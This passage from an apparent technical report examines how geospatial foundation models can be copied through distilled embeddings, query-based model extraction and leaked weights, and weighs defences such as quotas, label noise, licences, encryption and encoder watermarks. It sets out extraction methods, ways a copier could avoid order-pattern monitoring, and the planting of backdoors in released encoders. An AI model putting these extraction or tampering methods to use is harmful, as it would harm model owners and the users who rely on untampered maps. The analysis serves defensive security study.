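Random noise has a similar drawback, as a rough calculation shows. An AlphaEarth embedding has length 1 and 64 numbers, so a typical number is about 0.125 in size. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each number creates an error of length 8σ, mostly at right angles to the embedding. Rotating the embedding by 29 degrees, as far as BetaEarth's own errors do, would require a σ of about 0.07, more than half the size of a typical number.

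Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel would hardly affect a copier, because a network trained on n similar pixels learns something close to their average, in which the noise is only σ/√n. With 10,000 similar pixels, noise of 0.07 shrinks to 0.0007. A farmer averaging over a one-hectare field has only 100 pixels, so the remaining noise would be 0.007, ten times the copier's. Noise that was the same across all similar pixels would not average out, but it would distort everyone's results equally.

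### Marked embeddings

A provider could try to recognise copies, rather than prevent them, by hiding a mark in the embeddings that a student model would reproduce. Pérez Gort and Cortesi hide a watermark in the last digits of stored measurements, but their method would not work here. BetaEarth's values typically differ from Google's by about 0.06, which is enough to erase a mark in the last digits.

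A mark would have to be a pattern that the student learns. The provider might shift the embeddings of one unusual landscape, such as salt flats, slightly in a secret direction. The shift could be much smaller than the student's errors, because the provider can average over thousands of pixels to detect it. But the pattern must depend on something visible in the images. If the provider chose the marked places by coordinates alone, a student like BetaEarth, which receives no coordinates, would have little way to learn it.

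Such a mark is a small, deliberate error in scientific data, and a geologist who studies salt flats could reasonably object to it. Before adding one, a provider could look for accidental marks. Google says that its embeddings still contain faint traces of satellite tracks and gaps in the data. If a student model reproduced those traces in the same places, it would be hard to explain as an independent model. Searching for them also leaves the data unchanged for the archive's users. No one has reported trying this on BetaEarth.

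A mark could expose only a copier who hid the source, because anyone may train on AlphaEarth's embeddings if they give credit.

### Restricted access

The remaining option is to limit who gets the embeddings or how many they get. Export costs once did this to some extent. *OlmoEarth* reports a cost of about $290 to export AlphaEarth's embeddings for 100,000 crops of 32 by 32 pixels from Google's Earth Engine. At the same price per pixel, exporting BetaEarth's training tiles would have cost around $160,000, though larger tiles are probably cheaper per pixel.

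That barrier to getting the embeddings has gone. Source Cooperative, a data-sharing site, hosts a copy of the archive under the same licence, and Amazon's directory of open data lists that copy (AWS, *Google Satellite Embedding V1*). CNG (2025), a group that promotes cloud-hosted map data, celebrated that the next team would not have to work out how to access the embeddings. Google now pays the download charges for its own copy. If Google changed its mind, the outside copies would remain, and people who hold them could keep using them under the licence.

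Withholding future years would not help much either. Google designed the embeddings to be comparable from year to year, so a student model trained on data from 2023 can embed images from 2026. To prevent this, Google would have to switch to a new model with incompatible embeddings, which would also break every classifier users have built on the current ones.

A provider that has not yet published any embeddings could still set a quota, but it would have to be low. BetaEarth used 4% of one year's embeddings, and Czerkawski does not report how well a copy trained on less would perform. Even a quota just below 5.7 million square kilometres would be too small for a crop map of the United States or Australia.

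Google could also rely on a contract. An archived version of its terms for Maps customers in the European Economic Area forbids them to use preview products to re-create the features of another Google product. If the same terms cover the custom embeddings, a customer who trained a copy would breach them. Google would still have to discover the copy, and the contract would not bind someone who received the embeddings from a customer.

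Scientists, however, make use of open embeddings. By May 2026 there was enough work for a systematic review, *AlphaEarth Foundations (AEF) in Earth Observation* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). *Extending Dynamic World Surface Water Mapping to Sentinel-1 with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) combines the yearly embeddings with radar to map water, which is valuable where clouds block the view. Its training used the copy of the embeddings at Source Cooperative, not Google's. Academics who wanted a free sample of the custom embeddings, by contrast, had to apply by September 2026, and Google chooses who gets one.

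Keeping a model closed also protects less than it used to, because would-be copiers have good open models to choose from. In Ball and colleagues' own tests on 14 datasets not used to develop TESSERA v2, its largest student scored 0.647 and AlphaEarth scored 0.590. Ball and colleagues have dedicated the students and the teacher to the public domain, and offer the teacher mainly so that others can distil it. Johnson, Bastani and colleagues (2026) describe a service that exports embeddings from OlmoEarth, which is also open.

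For AlphaEarth, then, degrading or closing the yearly archive would harm researchers considerably and do little to hinder copying. Google currently publishes the yearly embeddings openly and controls access to the monthly and weekly ones. This seems a sensible compromise because it withholds the outputs that a student model can't easily infer from the free archive. The balance would be different for a company whose model had no open rival and whose embeddings nobody had downloaded yet.

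## Copying a fine-tuned model by querying it

A company might fine-tune a geospatial foundation model such as Prithvi on its own field records, keep it on a server without publishing its weights or embeddings, and charge customers for each crop map. A customer can still copy the model by sending it images, saving the maps it returns and training another model on the image-map pairs.

Someone who copies a fine-tuned model by querying it gets less information per pixel than Czerkawski got from AlphaEarth's archive. An AlphaEarth embedding contains 512 bits per pixel, whereas a map with ten crop classes provides at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The copier also has to pay for every answer, but the copy only has to do one task.

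*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) was an early demonstration of the method. In one test, the researchers copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. Without the copy, reconstructing the faces would have taken about 20 times as many queries. A company that trains a model on confidential field records could therefore have those records exposed, in addition to losing sales, if someone copies the model.

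### Accuracy and agreement

A copy can be good in two different ways. Suppose f is the original model, g is the copy, and yᵢ is the correct label for test image xᵢ. Then

accuracy = share of test images where g(xᵢ) = yᵢ

agreement = share of test images where g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)

For example, a service labels 100 tiles as forest or cleared land and gets 90 right. Copy A also gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are on different tiles, so it disagrees with the service on 20 tiles and its agreement is 80%. Copy B repeats all ten of the service's mistakes and adds two of its own, so its accuracy is 88% and its agreement is 98%.

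A rival who wants to sell cheap maps would prefer copy A. Copy B would be more useful for designing adversarial examples. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), these examples are likely to work on the original model if the copy is similar to it.

### Whether foundation models are easier to copy

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested whether classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models are easier to copy than older networks. They used ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), Indoor-67 (67 kinds of indoor scene) and Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object). For each collection, they trained seven classifiers as targets for copying. Four were ResNets pre-trained on 1.2 million photographs, and three were vision transformers pre-trained on 14 million.

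The copier sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs and received only the most likely label for each. For the main copy, the copier started from the publicly available pre-trained ViT-L/16, the largest of the transformers, and trained only its final layer. The table shows results for the smallest ResNet and the largest transformer when the owner had also trained only the final layer.

| Collection | Original model | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Agreement |
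|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 98% | 95% | 94% |
| Indoor-67 | ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 40% |
| Indoor-67 | ViT-L/16 | 87% | 59% | 61% |
| Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | 68% | 47% | 46% |
| Caltech-256 | ViT-L/16 | 94% | 63% | 63% |

The copy agreed with the transformer much more often than with the ResNet in all three collections. In the first row, the copy was more accurate than the original, even though the two disagreed on more than a quarter of the images.

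The copies were much worse when there were many classes. With 256 classes, 5,000 queries provide about 20 answers per class, compared with 500 per class for CIFAR-10. Few customers would switch from a model with 94% accuracy to one with 63%. Many crop and land-cover maps have around ten classes, like CIFAR-10.

How closely the copy matched the original also depended on the model the copier started from. When the original was a medium-sized transformer trained on Indoor-67, a copy based on ViT-L/16 agreed with it 47% of the time, compared with 25% for a copy based on ResNet-34. Raj and Varma also varied the number of queries from 2,000 to 20,000. The transformers were easier to copy than the ResNets throughout this range, and extra queries improved the copies of the transformers more.

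Their explanation is that a foundation model's encoder already separates the classes well before fine-tuning, which they illustrate with plots of the embeddings. The owner's training adds little, so a copier with a similar encoder only has to reproduce that small addition. For example, if a company kept Prithvi's encoder unchanged and added one layer that sorts its 1,024-number embeddings into ten classes, that layer's 10,250 weights would be the only part of the model that isn't publicly downloadable.

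But the transformers in this test were also more accurate than the ResNets, which could explain part of the difference. When the owner trained all the layers, the ResNets' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80–85% to 97–98%, and the copies agreed with both kinds of model 90–94% of the time. On Caltech-256, the copy agreed with the largest ResNet more often than with the medium-sized transformer (62% against 57%). The transformers were still easier to copy on Indoor-67. So a company that chose an older network for protection would gain little, and any protection it gained might come from selling less accurate predictions.

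*Gecko* (2026) shows that knowing a model's encoder is not always enough to copy the model well. In the system it describes, customers run a public encoder on their own computers and send the encrypted output to the company, which applies a private final layer. In a test with 101 classes of photographs and 6,400 queries, an attacker who retrained a whole network reached 86% accuracy, while one who kept the exact public encoder and trained only a final layer reached 56%.

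Gecko's final layer is unusually hard to reproduce because it receives about 104,000 numbers from many levels of the encoder and has over 10 million weights. When the researchers gave it about as many numbers from only the encoder's last level, copies made with 200 to 5,000 queries were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate. A company building on Prithvi could try the same design, with or without the encryption.

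### What makes a copy better

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tried to find out which of an attacker's advantages matter most. They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10 that returned only labels, and attacked each in 180 ways, varying the copy's design, the images, the number of queries and how the queries were chosen.

The original's accuracy limited how often copies agreed with it. Even copies that had the same design as the original and were made using 45,000 of its training images reproduced 95% to 98% of its correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. A model that makes fewer mistakes is therefore easier to copy closely, which supports the view that accuracy explains part of Raj and Varma's result.

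Starting the copy from a pre-trained model helped most when queries were scarce. With 1,000 queries to the most accurate original model, a small network trained from scratch reached 48% agreement with the original, while a pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 83%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 90% and 95%.

The choice of query images also affected how closely the copy matched the original. With 10,000 queries, the ResNet-18 copy reached 92% agreement with the original using the original's training images, 86% using similar photographs from another collection, and 71% using images from an image generator. An attacker who tested the copy trained on generated images only on more generated images would overestimate its accuracy, which was 97% on generated images held out for testing but 70% on real photographs.

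Oliynyk and colleagues think earlier research overstated the value of knowing the original model's architecture. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 copied a ResNet-34 slightly better than another ResNet-34 did. Selecting the most informative images raised the copy's agreement with the original by three to five points when the attacker used generated images and 10,000 queries, but gave mixed results with fewer queries.

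### Satellite archives and whole maps

A search found no published test of copying a geospatial model through a query service. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a conference abstract about satellite monitoring for arms control, lists model extraction as one of four threats. The risk to map services therefore has to be inferred from tests on other kinds of images.

Someone copying a satellite-image model can easily find good images to query it with. A company that maps crops from Sentinel-2 images probably trained its model on the same public archive that the copier can download. The copier may not know which tiles the company used, but can choose others from the same region and season. These tiles are at least as favourable to the copier as the "similar photographs" in Oliynyk's tests.

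In medical imaging, another specialist field, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied a gallbladder cancer classifier using 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos (*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*). The original was 90% accurate. The copies were 62% to 77% accurate and agreed with the original 66% to 80% of the time, so suitable images alone did not guarantee a close copy.

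The best of these copies also learned from frames that the copier never sent to the service. The method, QueryWise, uses a first copy to guess labels for these extra images, then trains on that copy's most confident guesses. It raised one network's accuracy from 71% to 77% without more queries. A reviewer for the medical-imaging conference MICCAI objected that 5,000 images is a lot for most medical datasets. Satellite archives contain many millions, so a copier could use the method on a much larger scale.

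Map services also return far more information per query than the classifiers in most of these tests. A 224-by-224 tile has 50,176 pixels.

| Answer for one tile | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole tile | At most 1 bit | At most 3.3 bits |
| One label for every pixel | At most 50,176 bits | At most about 167,000 bits |

With 5,000 queries, the attacker would receive about 251 million pixel labels instead of 5,000 tile labels. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same field or forest. If each block of 16 by 16 pixels provided only one useful label, a tile would provide 196 and 5,000 tiles would provide 980,000.

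The closest evidence comes from brain scans. In *Stealing 3D Medical Segmentation Models via Collaborative Dual-Model Architecture*, Li, Yang and colleagues copied models that outline tumours in three dimensions, using 200 scans that the originals had not trained on. The copy's outlines overlapped the original's by 91% when the two models had the same design and by 86% when their designs differed. Choosing the scans at random instead gave overlaps of 90% and 85%. A scan contains many more points than a satellite tile, and tumours differ from crops, so 200 tiles might not be enough to copy a crop model. But the result suggests that experiments with one label per image greatly overstate the number of queries needed to copy a mapping model.

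### Limiting the number of queries

At Sentinel-2's resolution of 10 metres, a tile covers about 5 square kilometres. The 5,000 queries in Raj and Varma's test would cover 25,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sicily. A regional government might order that much for a single crop map, so a query limit low enough to stop someone from copying the model would also block legitimate customers. If 200 tiles were enough to copy it, they would cover only 1,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Greater London.

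A copier can also divide the queries among several accounts, as *ADS-C* (2026) points out. Checking customers' identities would make this harder, but several companies could still pool the maps they had bought.

Higher query prices might deter some copiers. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes an attack on a real image service that needed only $30 worth of queries. A map service could charge much more, but copiers will compare the price with the cost of collecting field records, which can be high in remote areas.

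### Hiding confidence scores

Many classifiers return a probability for each class, which shows an attacker how close the model came to choosing another answer. Withholding the probabilities makes copying harder, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that made the comparison found that probabilities produced better copies than labels alone. In one paper, the copy's accuracy fell from 88% with probabilities to 54% with labels, while in another, the copy's agreement with the original model fell only from 78% to 75%.

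Hiding the probabilities would probably protect a map service less than a photo classifier, because the copier would still receive a label for every pixel. It would also remove information that careful users want. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) asked researchers at a conservation monitoring centre what would most help them trust a model's output. Of the ten who answered, five chose a clear display of where the model is confident or uncertain, and three chose high benchmark accuracy. The sample is tiny, but the preference makes sense because a scientist with a limited field budget can use such a display to decide which places to visit.

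A company could compromise by marking each pixel as high, medium or low confidence. This adds at most 1.6 bits per pixel and still shows users where to be careful. Reducing the map's resolution from 10 to 30 metres would cut the number of labels by a factor of nine but make the map much less useful where fields are small.

### Adding errors

A service can also deliberately change some answers so that the copier learns from wrong labels. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that altered about 1% of labels, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) studied models that classify points in a network rather than images, and found that extraction still worked when the service changed 10% of its answers at random.

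Raj and colleagues tried three defences that use more sophisticated noise to alter the medical classifiers' output and mislead a copier. None consistently made the copies worse, and when one did, the original's accuracy usually fell too. According to *Caliber* (2026), existing defences of this kind also need manual tuning for each model, which is a burden for a company with separate models for many crops and countries.

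Even a few errors could seriously distort a map of rare events. Suppose loggers have cleared 0.5% of a forest and the service flips the labels of 1% of pixels at random. The map will show about 1.5% of the forest as cleared, three times the true figure. Users could filter out isolated pixels, but this would also remove small real clearings. As with noisy embeddings, random errors would hurt a copier less, because they average out in training.

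### Detecting suspicious customers

Many detection systems look for queries unlike those of ordinary customers, such as artificial patterns or pictures of the wrong subject. *MISLEADER* (2025) notes that most existing defences assume attackers' queries will differ in this way. It proposes answering queries with several differently designed models, each distilled from the original, to make the answers harder to imitate.

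An attacker trying to copy a crop-mapping model can send the service genuine satellite images of farmland, and each one will look normal. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that a monitor should not flag such images, because it would also flag honest customers.

The pattern of a customer's orders might reveal more than the images do. A farm insurer will probably order the same districts every season, while a copier would benefit from a few thousand scattered tiles covering as many crops and climates as possible. But statisticians who estimate a country's crop area also use scattered samples, and a copier could avoid suspicion by ordering one large, varied region. The company could ask a customer with unusual orders how they plan to use the maps, but the orders wouldn't be grounds for closing the account.

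## Licences and watermarks for copied weights

Someone who gets a model's weight file can run, fine-tune or tamper with the model itself, whereas a copy made through the model's outputs is only an approximation. The owners of several leading geospatial foundation models let anyone download the weights, change them and sell the result, so copying those weights isn't theft.

### What the owners allow

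A developer can release a model's code, weights, training data and embeddings under four different licences. The table compares Prithvi, TESSERA, AlphaEarth and Clay, an open model that also learned by predicting hidden parts of satellite images.

| Model | Code | Weights | Training data | Published embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | Openly released | Apache 2.0 | Openly released | None found |
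| Clay | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Public domain, Copernicus terms or CC-BY 4.0, depending on the source | ODC-By 1.0 or CC-BY 4.0, depending on the version |
| TESSERA | MIT | CC0 | Copernicus terms | CC0 |
| AlphaEarth | Closed | Closed | Mixed, including Wikipedia text under CC-BY-SA | CC-BY 4.0 |

Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost any use, including commercial use, as long as anyone who passes on the files keeps the copyright and licence notices. CC-BY requires credit, and ODC-By is a similar licence for databases. With CC0, the owner gives up copyright altogether, so users don't have to give credit.

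The Apache label for Prithvi comes from the page where Szwarcman and colleagues offer the larger version of the model. According to *Prithvi-EO*, the team has also released its fine-tuning workflows and training data. The entries for training data and for AlphaEarth's closed code and weights come from *Earth Embeddings as Products* (Fang, Stewart and colleagues, 2026).

Licence terms can change between versions of a model. The Clay Foundation (2023) now applies Apache 2.0 to its code and trained weights, and its download page lists the same licence. But the foundation's *Pretrained Model release v1.0*, which documents an earlier version, puts the weights under OpenRAIL-M, a licence that prohibits certain uses. Anyone who builds on a model should save a copy of the licence along with the weights.

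TESSERA's terms are less strict than they look. The project's main page, the University of Cambridge's *TESSERA*, releases the weights under CC0 but says an acceptable use policy also governs their use. TESSERA's *Acceptable use policy* asks users to consider privacy and cite the project, but it describes its guidelines as advisory and adds no legal restrictions to CC0. A company could therefore sell TESSERA under another name without credit and not break the licence.

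Some models that anyone can download have licences that restrict how the models are used. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) surveys licences as of July 2026 and reports that OlmoEarth's custom licence rules out certain commercial uses. A company could therefore download OlmoEarth legally and then break the licence by using it in a prohibited product.

### Wrongs that remain under an open licence

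The simplest way to break a licence is to leave out the required credit. Google requires users of AlphaEarth's embeddings to include a specific sentence naming Google and Google DeepMind as the producers. A company that sells maps based on the embeddings and leaves out this sentence breaks the licence, though it could have used the embeddings legally for free by including it.

Share-alike terms are easier to break by accident. They require anyone who publishes a derived product to use the same licence as the original. The Major TOM satellite tiles are under a share-alike licence, CC-BY-SA 4.0. Stewart and colleagues conclude that embeddings computed from these tiles must use it too, and add that many companies avoid share-alike data because they would have to share whatever they built from it.

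The share-alike duty depends on where the images came from. LGND published Clay embeddings for almost the whole world under CC-BY 4.0. It arranged them on Major TOM's grid but took the images from a public Sentinel-2 archive on Amazon's servers, not from Major TOM's own tiles. Whether training on share-alike material also binds the finished model is a harder legal question. AlphaEarth learned partly from Wikipedia text under CC-BY-SA, yet Google publishes the embeddings under the less demanding CC-BY.

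Passing off a tampered copy as the original can do far more harm than either of these breaches. Apache 2.0 allows people to change Prithvi's weights, but they must mark the changed files, and the licence gives them no right to use IBM's or NASA's trademarks. Someone who planted a backdoor and republished the file as the original Prithvi would break these terms. IBM and NASA would then have grounds for a complaint, but a relief agency would still need a file hash or signature to detect the change.

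### Closed weights on a customer's computers

A closed model's weights may be copied only with the owner's approval. How easily someone could make an unauthorised copy depends on where the weights are.

ExecutiveBiz describes a 2026 partnership between Google and Vantor, a satellite-imagery company formerly called Maxar Intelligence. Vantor's customers can run Google Earth AI's imagery models on their own premises and refine them with their own data. These models find roads, buildings and disaster damage. Some of the customers' sites are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Google Maps Platform describes AlphaEarth as part of Google Earth AI, but the partnership announcement does not name it among the models Vantor installs.

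An air gap keeps out hackers on the internet and protects the customer's secrets well. It protects Google's weights less well, because they are on a computer that someone else controls. An administrator at the site could copy them to a memory stick. AlphaEarth's 480 million weights would take up only about 1.9 gigabytes at four bytes each.

| Where the weights are | Who could copy them | What the owner can do |
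|---|---|---|
| The owner's servers | An employee or an intruder | Watch who opens the file, limit queries and shut out a suspicious user |
| A customer's isolated site | An administrator, or anyone who gets into the machine room | Encrypt the file, restrict access by contract and mark each copy |
| A satellite | The people who prepare or upload the model | Control the copies on the ground |

The air gap also hides extraction, because Google would see none of the customer's queries.

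Encrypting the weight file protects it if someone steals a disk or intercepts a delivery. But the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator may be able to copy them from memory then. Some processors and GPUs have protected memory that even the administrator cannot read. The owner can withhold the decryption key until the hardware proves which program it is running. At an air-gapped site, the key has to come from a device on the premises, so the owner can't withdraw it remotely if the customer breaks the contract.

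Ordinary access rules still help. A site can require two people to approve any export of the weights, disable ports for portable drives and keep a log that administrators cannot edit. Fine-tuning complicates this because customers who train the whole model need to change its weights and will want to save the result. The owner could lock the encoder and let customers train only a decoder, which would work for many mapping tasks, although the maps might be somewhat less accurate.

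### Prithvi in orbit

The risks are different for Prithvi because it is open, so theft is not a worry. NASA reports that researchers from Adelaide University and Australia's SmartSat Cooperative Research Centre uploaded a compressed version to the Kanyini satellite and to a computer on the International Space Station, and tested it on detecting floods and clouds. Andrew Du, who led the work, said he would have had to train his own foundation model if Prithvi were not open.

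Tampering is the greater concern. The operators can add a task by uploading a small decoder that uses the encoder already on board, so a backdoor in the encoder could affect every later task. It would also be hard to remove, because active satellites often lack the bandwidth for large updates. The best time to check the encoder is therefore before it is uploaded. Compression changes the file's hash, so the team would have to sign its own compressed version.

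If a company put a closed model on a satellite, the copy in orbit would be hard to steal. But the people who compress the model, test it and send it to the ground station all need copies too, and these are much easier to steal.

### Export controls

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain software that automates geospatial image analysis, except to Canada. The rule covered only software in which users mark objects such as vehicles or houses through a graphical interface and then train a convolutional network to find more of them. An encoder like Prithvi doesn't fit that description because it is a transformer and has no such interface.

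The listing was also temporary and would lapse unless the department renewed or replaced it. A company that wants to install a closed model abroad should therefore check the current Commerce Control List rather than rely on the original rule or its expiry date. These controls matter more for a model like Google's than for Prithvi, because they usually don't cover openly published software.

### Writing a message into an encoder

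If weights leak, a watermark may help the owner prove where a suspicious model came from. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) describes a watermark for general image encoders that relies on secret images and two small extra networks. The paper calls these networks an encoder and a decoder, but this report calls them the writer and the reader to avoid confusion with the parts of a geospatial model.

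The owner picks 1,000 images and gives each one a random message of 32 bits, or 32 zeros and ones. For each image, the method then works as follows:

1. The first half of the model processes the image as usual.
2. The writer takes one channel (one layer of the numbers produced so far), combines it with the message and puts the altered channel back.
3. The second half of the model turns the result into an embedding.
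4. The reader converts the embedding into 32 numbers and rounds each to 0 or 1.

The owner trains the writer, the reader and the second half of the model together. In slightly simplified form, the loss is

L = ‖z − z̃‖ + λ · ‖m − m′‖₁

where z is the original model's embedding of an image, z̃ is the marked model's, m is the message and m′ is what the reader recovers. The first term keeps the embeddings close to the original ones so that the model remains useful. The second penalises wrong bits, and λ sets the balance.

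The writer's position strongly affects whether the reader can recover the message. In large vision models, a few internal numbers become extremely large from a certain block of layers onwards and strongly influence everything after it. In CLIP, which has 24 blocks, this starts at block 12. The reader never recovered a complete message with the writer at block 1, 2, 10 or 11, but recovered 94% of messages without error with the writer at block 12. The large numbers can't fully explain this, because the rate fell to 48% at block 14 and rose again to 94% at block 15.

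To test a suspicious model, the owner inserts the writer into the middle of it, runs the secret images and checks whether the reader recovers the messages. This requires the model's weights, which a thief is unlikely to hand over without a court order.

*RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) instead puts the watermark writer in front of the model, to alter each image before the model receives it. The owner then needs only the embeddings that the suspect model produces for these images. This would work on a service that accepts customers' own images and returns embeddings, but not on one that returns only finished maps, or one where the provider chooses the imagery, such as Google's on-demand embeddings.

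RandMark also adds random noise to each secret image and repeats the test several times. The owner averages the number of wrong bits and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes as the marked model on the same noisy images. Copies tended to make the same mistakes as the marked model, while the mistakes of unrelated models had almost no connection to them.

### Detection after fine-tuning and pruning

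A thief will probably change a stolen model, if only to adapt it to a task. Chistyakova and Pautov fine-tuned every layer of watermarked models with ten passes through new data. They also tried pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, often to make a model smaller.

The table shows the share of secret images on which each method recognised a copy of DINOv2. For comparison, it includes ADV-TRA, an older method that leaves the model unchanged and looks for images that the model classifies in a telltale way.

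| Model tested | ActiveMark | RandMark | ADV-TRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy fine-tuned to classify products | 99.8–100% | 87% | 12–70% |
| Copy fine-tuned to classify pets | 84% | Not reported | 2% |
| Copy fine-tuned to outline food | 99% | 75% | 0% |
| Copy with 20% of weights removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with 40% of weights removed | 49.5% | 100% | 9% |
| Separately trained version of DINOv2 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
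| CLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both watermarks survived fine-tuning well, probably because the new training images never contain the hidden signal, as with a backdoor in an encoder. ActiveMark did better after fine-tuning and RandMark did better after heavy pruning. The pruning result is hard to judge because neither paper reports how well the pruned models still worked, and a thief would gain nothing by removing a watermark if this also ruined the model.

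ADV-TRA is a weak baseline because it was built for classifiers, and fine-tuning for a new task replaces the classes it relies on. RandMark's comparison is also less fair because the 2% classification score it gives ADV-TRA is the one ActiveMark reports for pets, while RandMark's own classification test used product photographs.

The unmarked DINOv2 from which the marked model was made would be a much harder test of false matches than the two unrelated models in the table, because most of its weights could be identical to the marked model's. Chistyakova and Pautov include models fine-tuned from unmarked originals in their definition of unrelated models, but they don't report separate results for them. An owner should test the unmarked original before accusing anyone, since a rival may have started from the same public model.

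### The chance of matching by luck

Suppose that an unrelated model gets each bit right with a probability of one half, as if by tossing a coin. The chance that at least 28 of the 32 bits match is the number of ways to get at most four bits wrong, divided by the number of possible messages:

(1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960) / 2³² = 41,449 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00001

This is about 1 in 104,000 for a single image. The table also gives the number of chance matches to expect among the owner's 1,000 images.

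| Matching bits required | Chance for one image | Expected matches in 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.0000002 |
| 28 or more | 1 in 104,000 | 0.01 |
| 27 or more | 1 in 17,700 | 0.06 |

When a match requires 28 bits, the chance of one or more lucky matches in the whole set is about 1%, and the chance of three or more is about one in seven million. If the coin-toss assumption holds, just a handful of matching images would give the owner strong evidence.

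The assumption could fail because the writer puts the correct message into the suspect model during the test, and some of that signal might pass through even a model with no watermark. If this raised the chance of getting each bit right from 50% to 70%, about 19 of the 1,000 images would match at 28 bits or more. That is far fewer than the hundreds that matched in real copies, but enough to mislead an owner who treated three matches as proof. Testing many unrelated models would show where to set the threshold.

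Chistyakova and Pautov set a very high threshold for a match, requiring 27 matching bits. They suggest treating a model as a copy if at least 750 images match and as unrelated if no more than 600 do. They calculate that this rule would wrongly identify an unrelated model as a copy about once in 10,000 cases and miss a real copy about once in a million.

These error rates are not reliable, because the formula uses the chance of matching one bit as if it were the chance of matching a whole message. An unrelated model gets about half the bits right, so the formula gives an expected 500 or so matching images, when the true figure should be close to zero. This probably explains the high cut-off. ActiveMark recognised the heavily pruned copy on about 495 images, so the rule would not identify it as a copy, even though 495 matches would be overwhelming evidence of copying under the coin-toss calculation.

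### The effect on accuracy

A watermark is of little use if it makes the model noticeably worse. Both methods penalise changes to the embeddings during training, but the papers contain almost no evidence of how much the watermark reduces accuracy. *ActiveMark* gives no accuracy figures for the marked models.

For *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov fine-tuned a watermarked CLIP to outline objects. After five passes through the data, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.46 for a model watermarked with an older method, and the watermark reader still recovered 97% of the watermark. *RandMark* does not report the score of an unwatermarked CLIP with the same training, so it is unclear whether the watermark lowered the score.

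The comparison would take little compute for a geospatial model. The owner of Prithvi could fine-tune a marked and an unmarked copy on the 446 flood images and compare the maps. Comparing the embeddings directly would also be worthwhile, because even a small shift could affect users who had already trained classifiers on the unmarked version. To avoid this, the owner should add the watermark before the first release.

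### What would change for satellite images

Chistyakova and Pautov tested their method only on CLIP and DINOv2, using everyday photographs. Both models are transformers, like Prithvi, so the method could probably be adapted to it. The owner would need secret satellite tiles with all six bands and four dates, and would have to find where Prithvi's activations become unusually large. Finding this took only 100 images for CLIP and DINOv2.

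Flood mapping might disturb the watermark less than the tests did, because the food dataset has 7,118 images, 16 times as many as the flood dataset. Users who freeze Prithvi's encoder leave the watermark intact. The effect of compression is harder to predict. Besides pruning a model, engineers often shrink it by storing each weight less precisely, which neither paper tests. A watermark on Prithvi would be more useful if it survived the kind of compression used to fit the model on a satellite.

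### From a match to proof of ownership

A watermark match suggests that a suspicious model descends from the marked one, but not that anyone did wrong, since every legitimate flood or crop model built on a watermarked Prithvi would match too. The owner could use a match to show that a company had left out the required notices. A match would not reveal tampering, because a watermark that survives fine-tuning would probably also survive the planting of a backdoor. Someone who took the watermark as a seal of quality might even trust the tampered copy more.

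A match is more incriminating for a closed model, since no outsider should have the weights. An owner could also give each customer a differently marked copy to find out who leaked it. Marking is quick enough for this, as ActiveMark took about 35 minutes on one A100, compared with 28 hours of preparation for ADV-TRA. But the copies would all come from the same original and differ only slightly. Chistyakova and Pautov do not report whether the reader for one customer's copy would also report a match on another's, which could lead the owner to accuse the wrong customer.

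A court would also have to consider whether the claimant faked the evidence. The writer and reader are trained networks, so a dishonest claimant might train a new pair to find a message in a rival's model. An honest owner can guard against this suspicion by publishing a hash of the secret images, messages, writer and reader before releasing the model. The hash reveals nothing about them, but later shows that they existed before the dispute. The owner should also withhold some of the secret images from court, because a thief could train the model to fail on any that are revealed there.

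Licences and watermarks do not prevent copying. If a thief uses the weights privately or at an air-gapped site, the owner may never get to test the model for a watermark.

Distillation may remove the watermark altogether. The student learns from the teacher's embeddings of ordinary images, which never pass through the writer, so nothing in its training requires it to carry the hidden message. A model like BetaEarth, whose developer never had AlphaEarth's weights, would be unlikely to inherit a watermark of this kind. Chistyakova and Pautov count distilled students among the copies that a watermark should detect, but neither paper reports a test on one.
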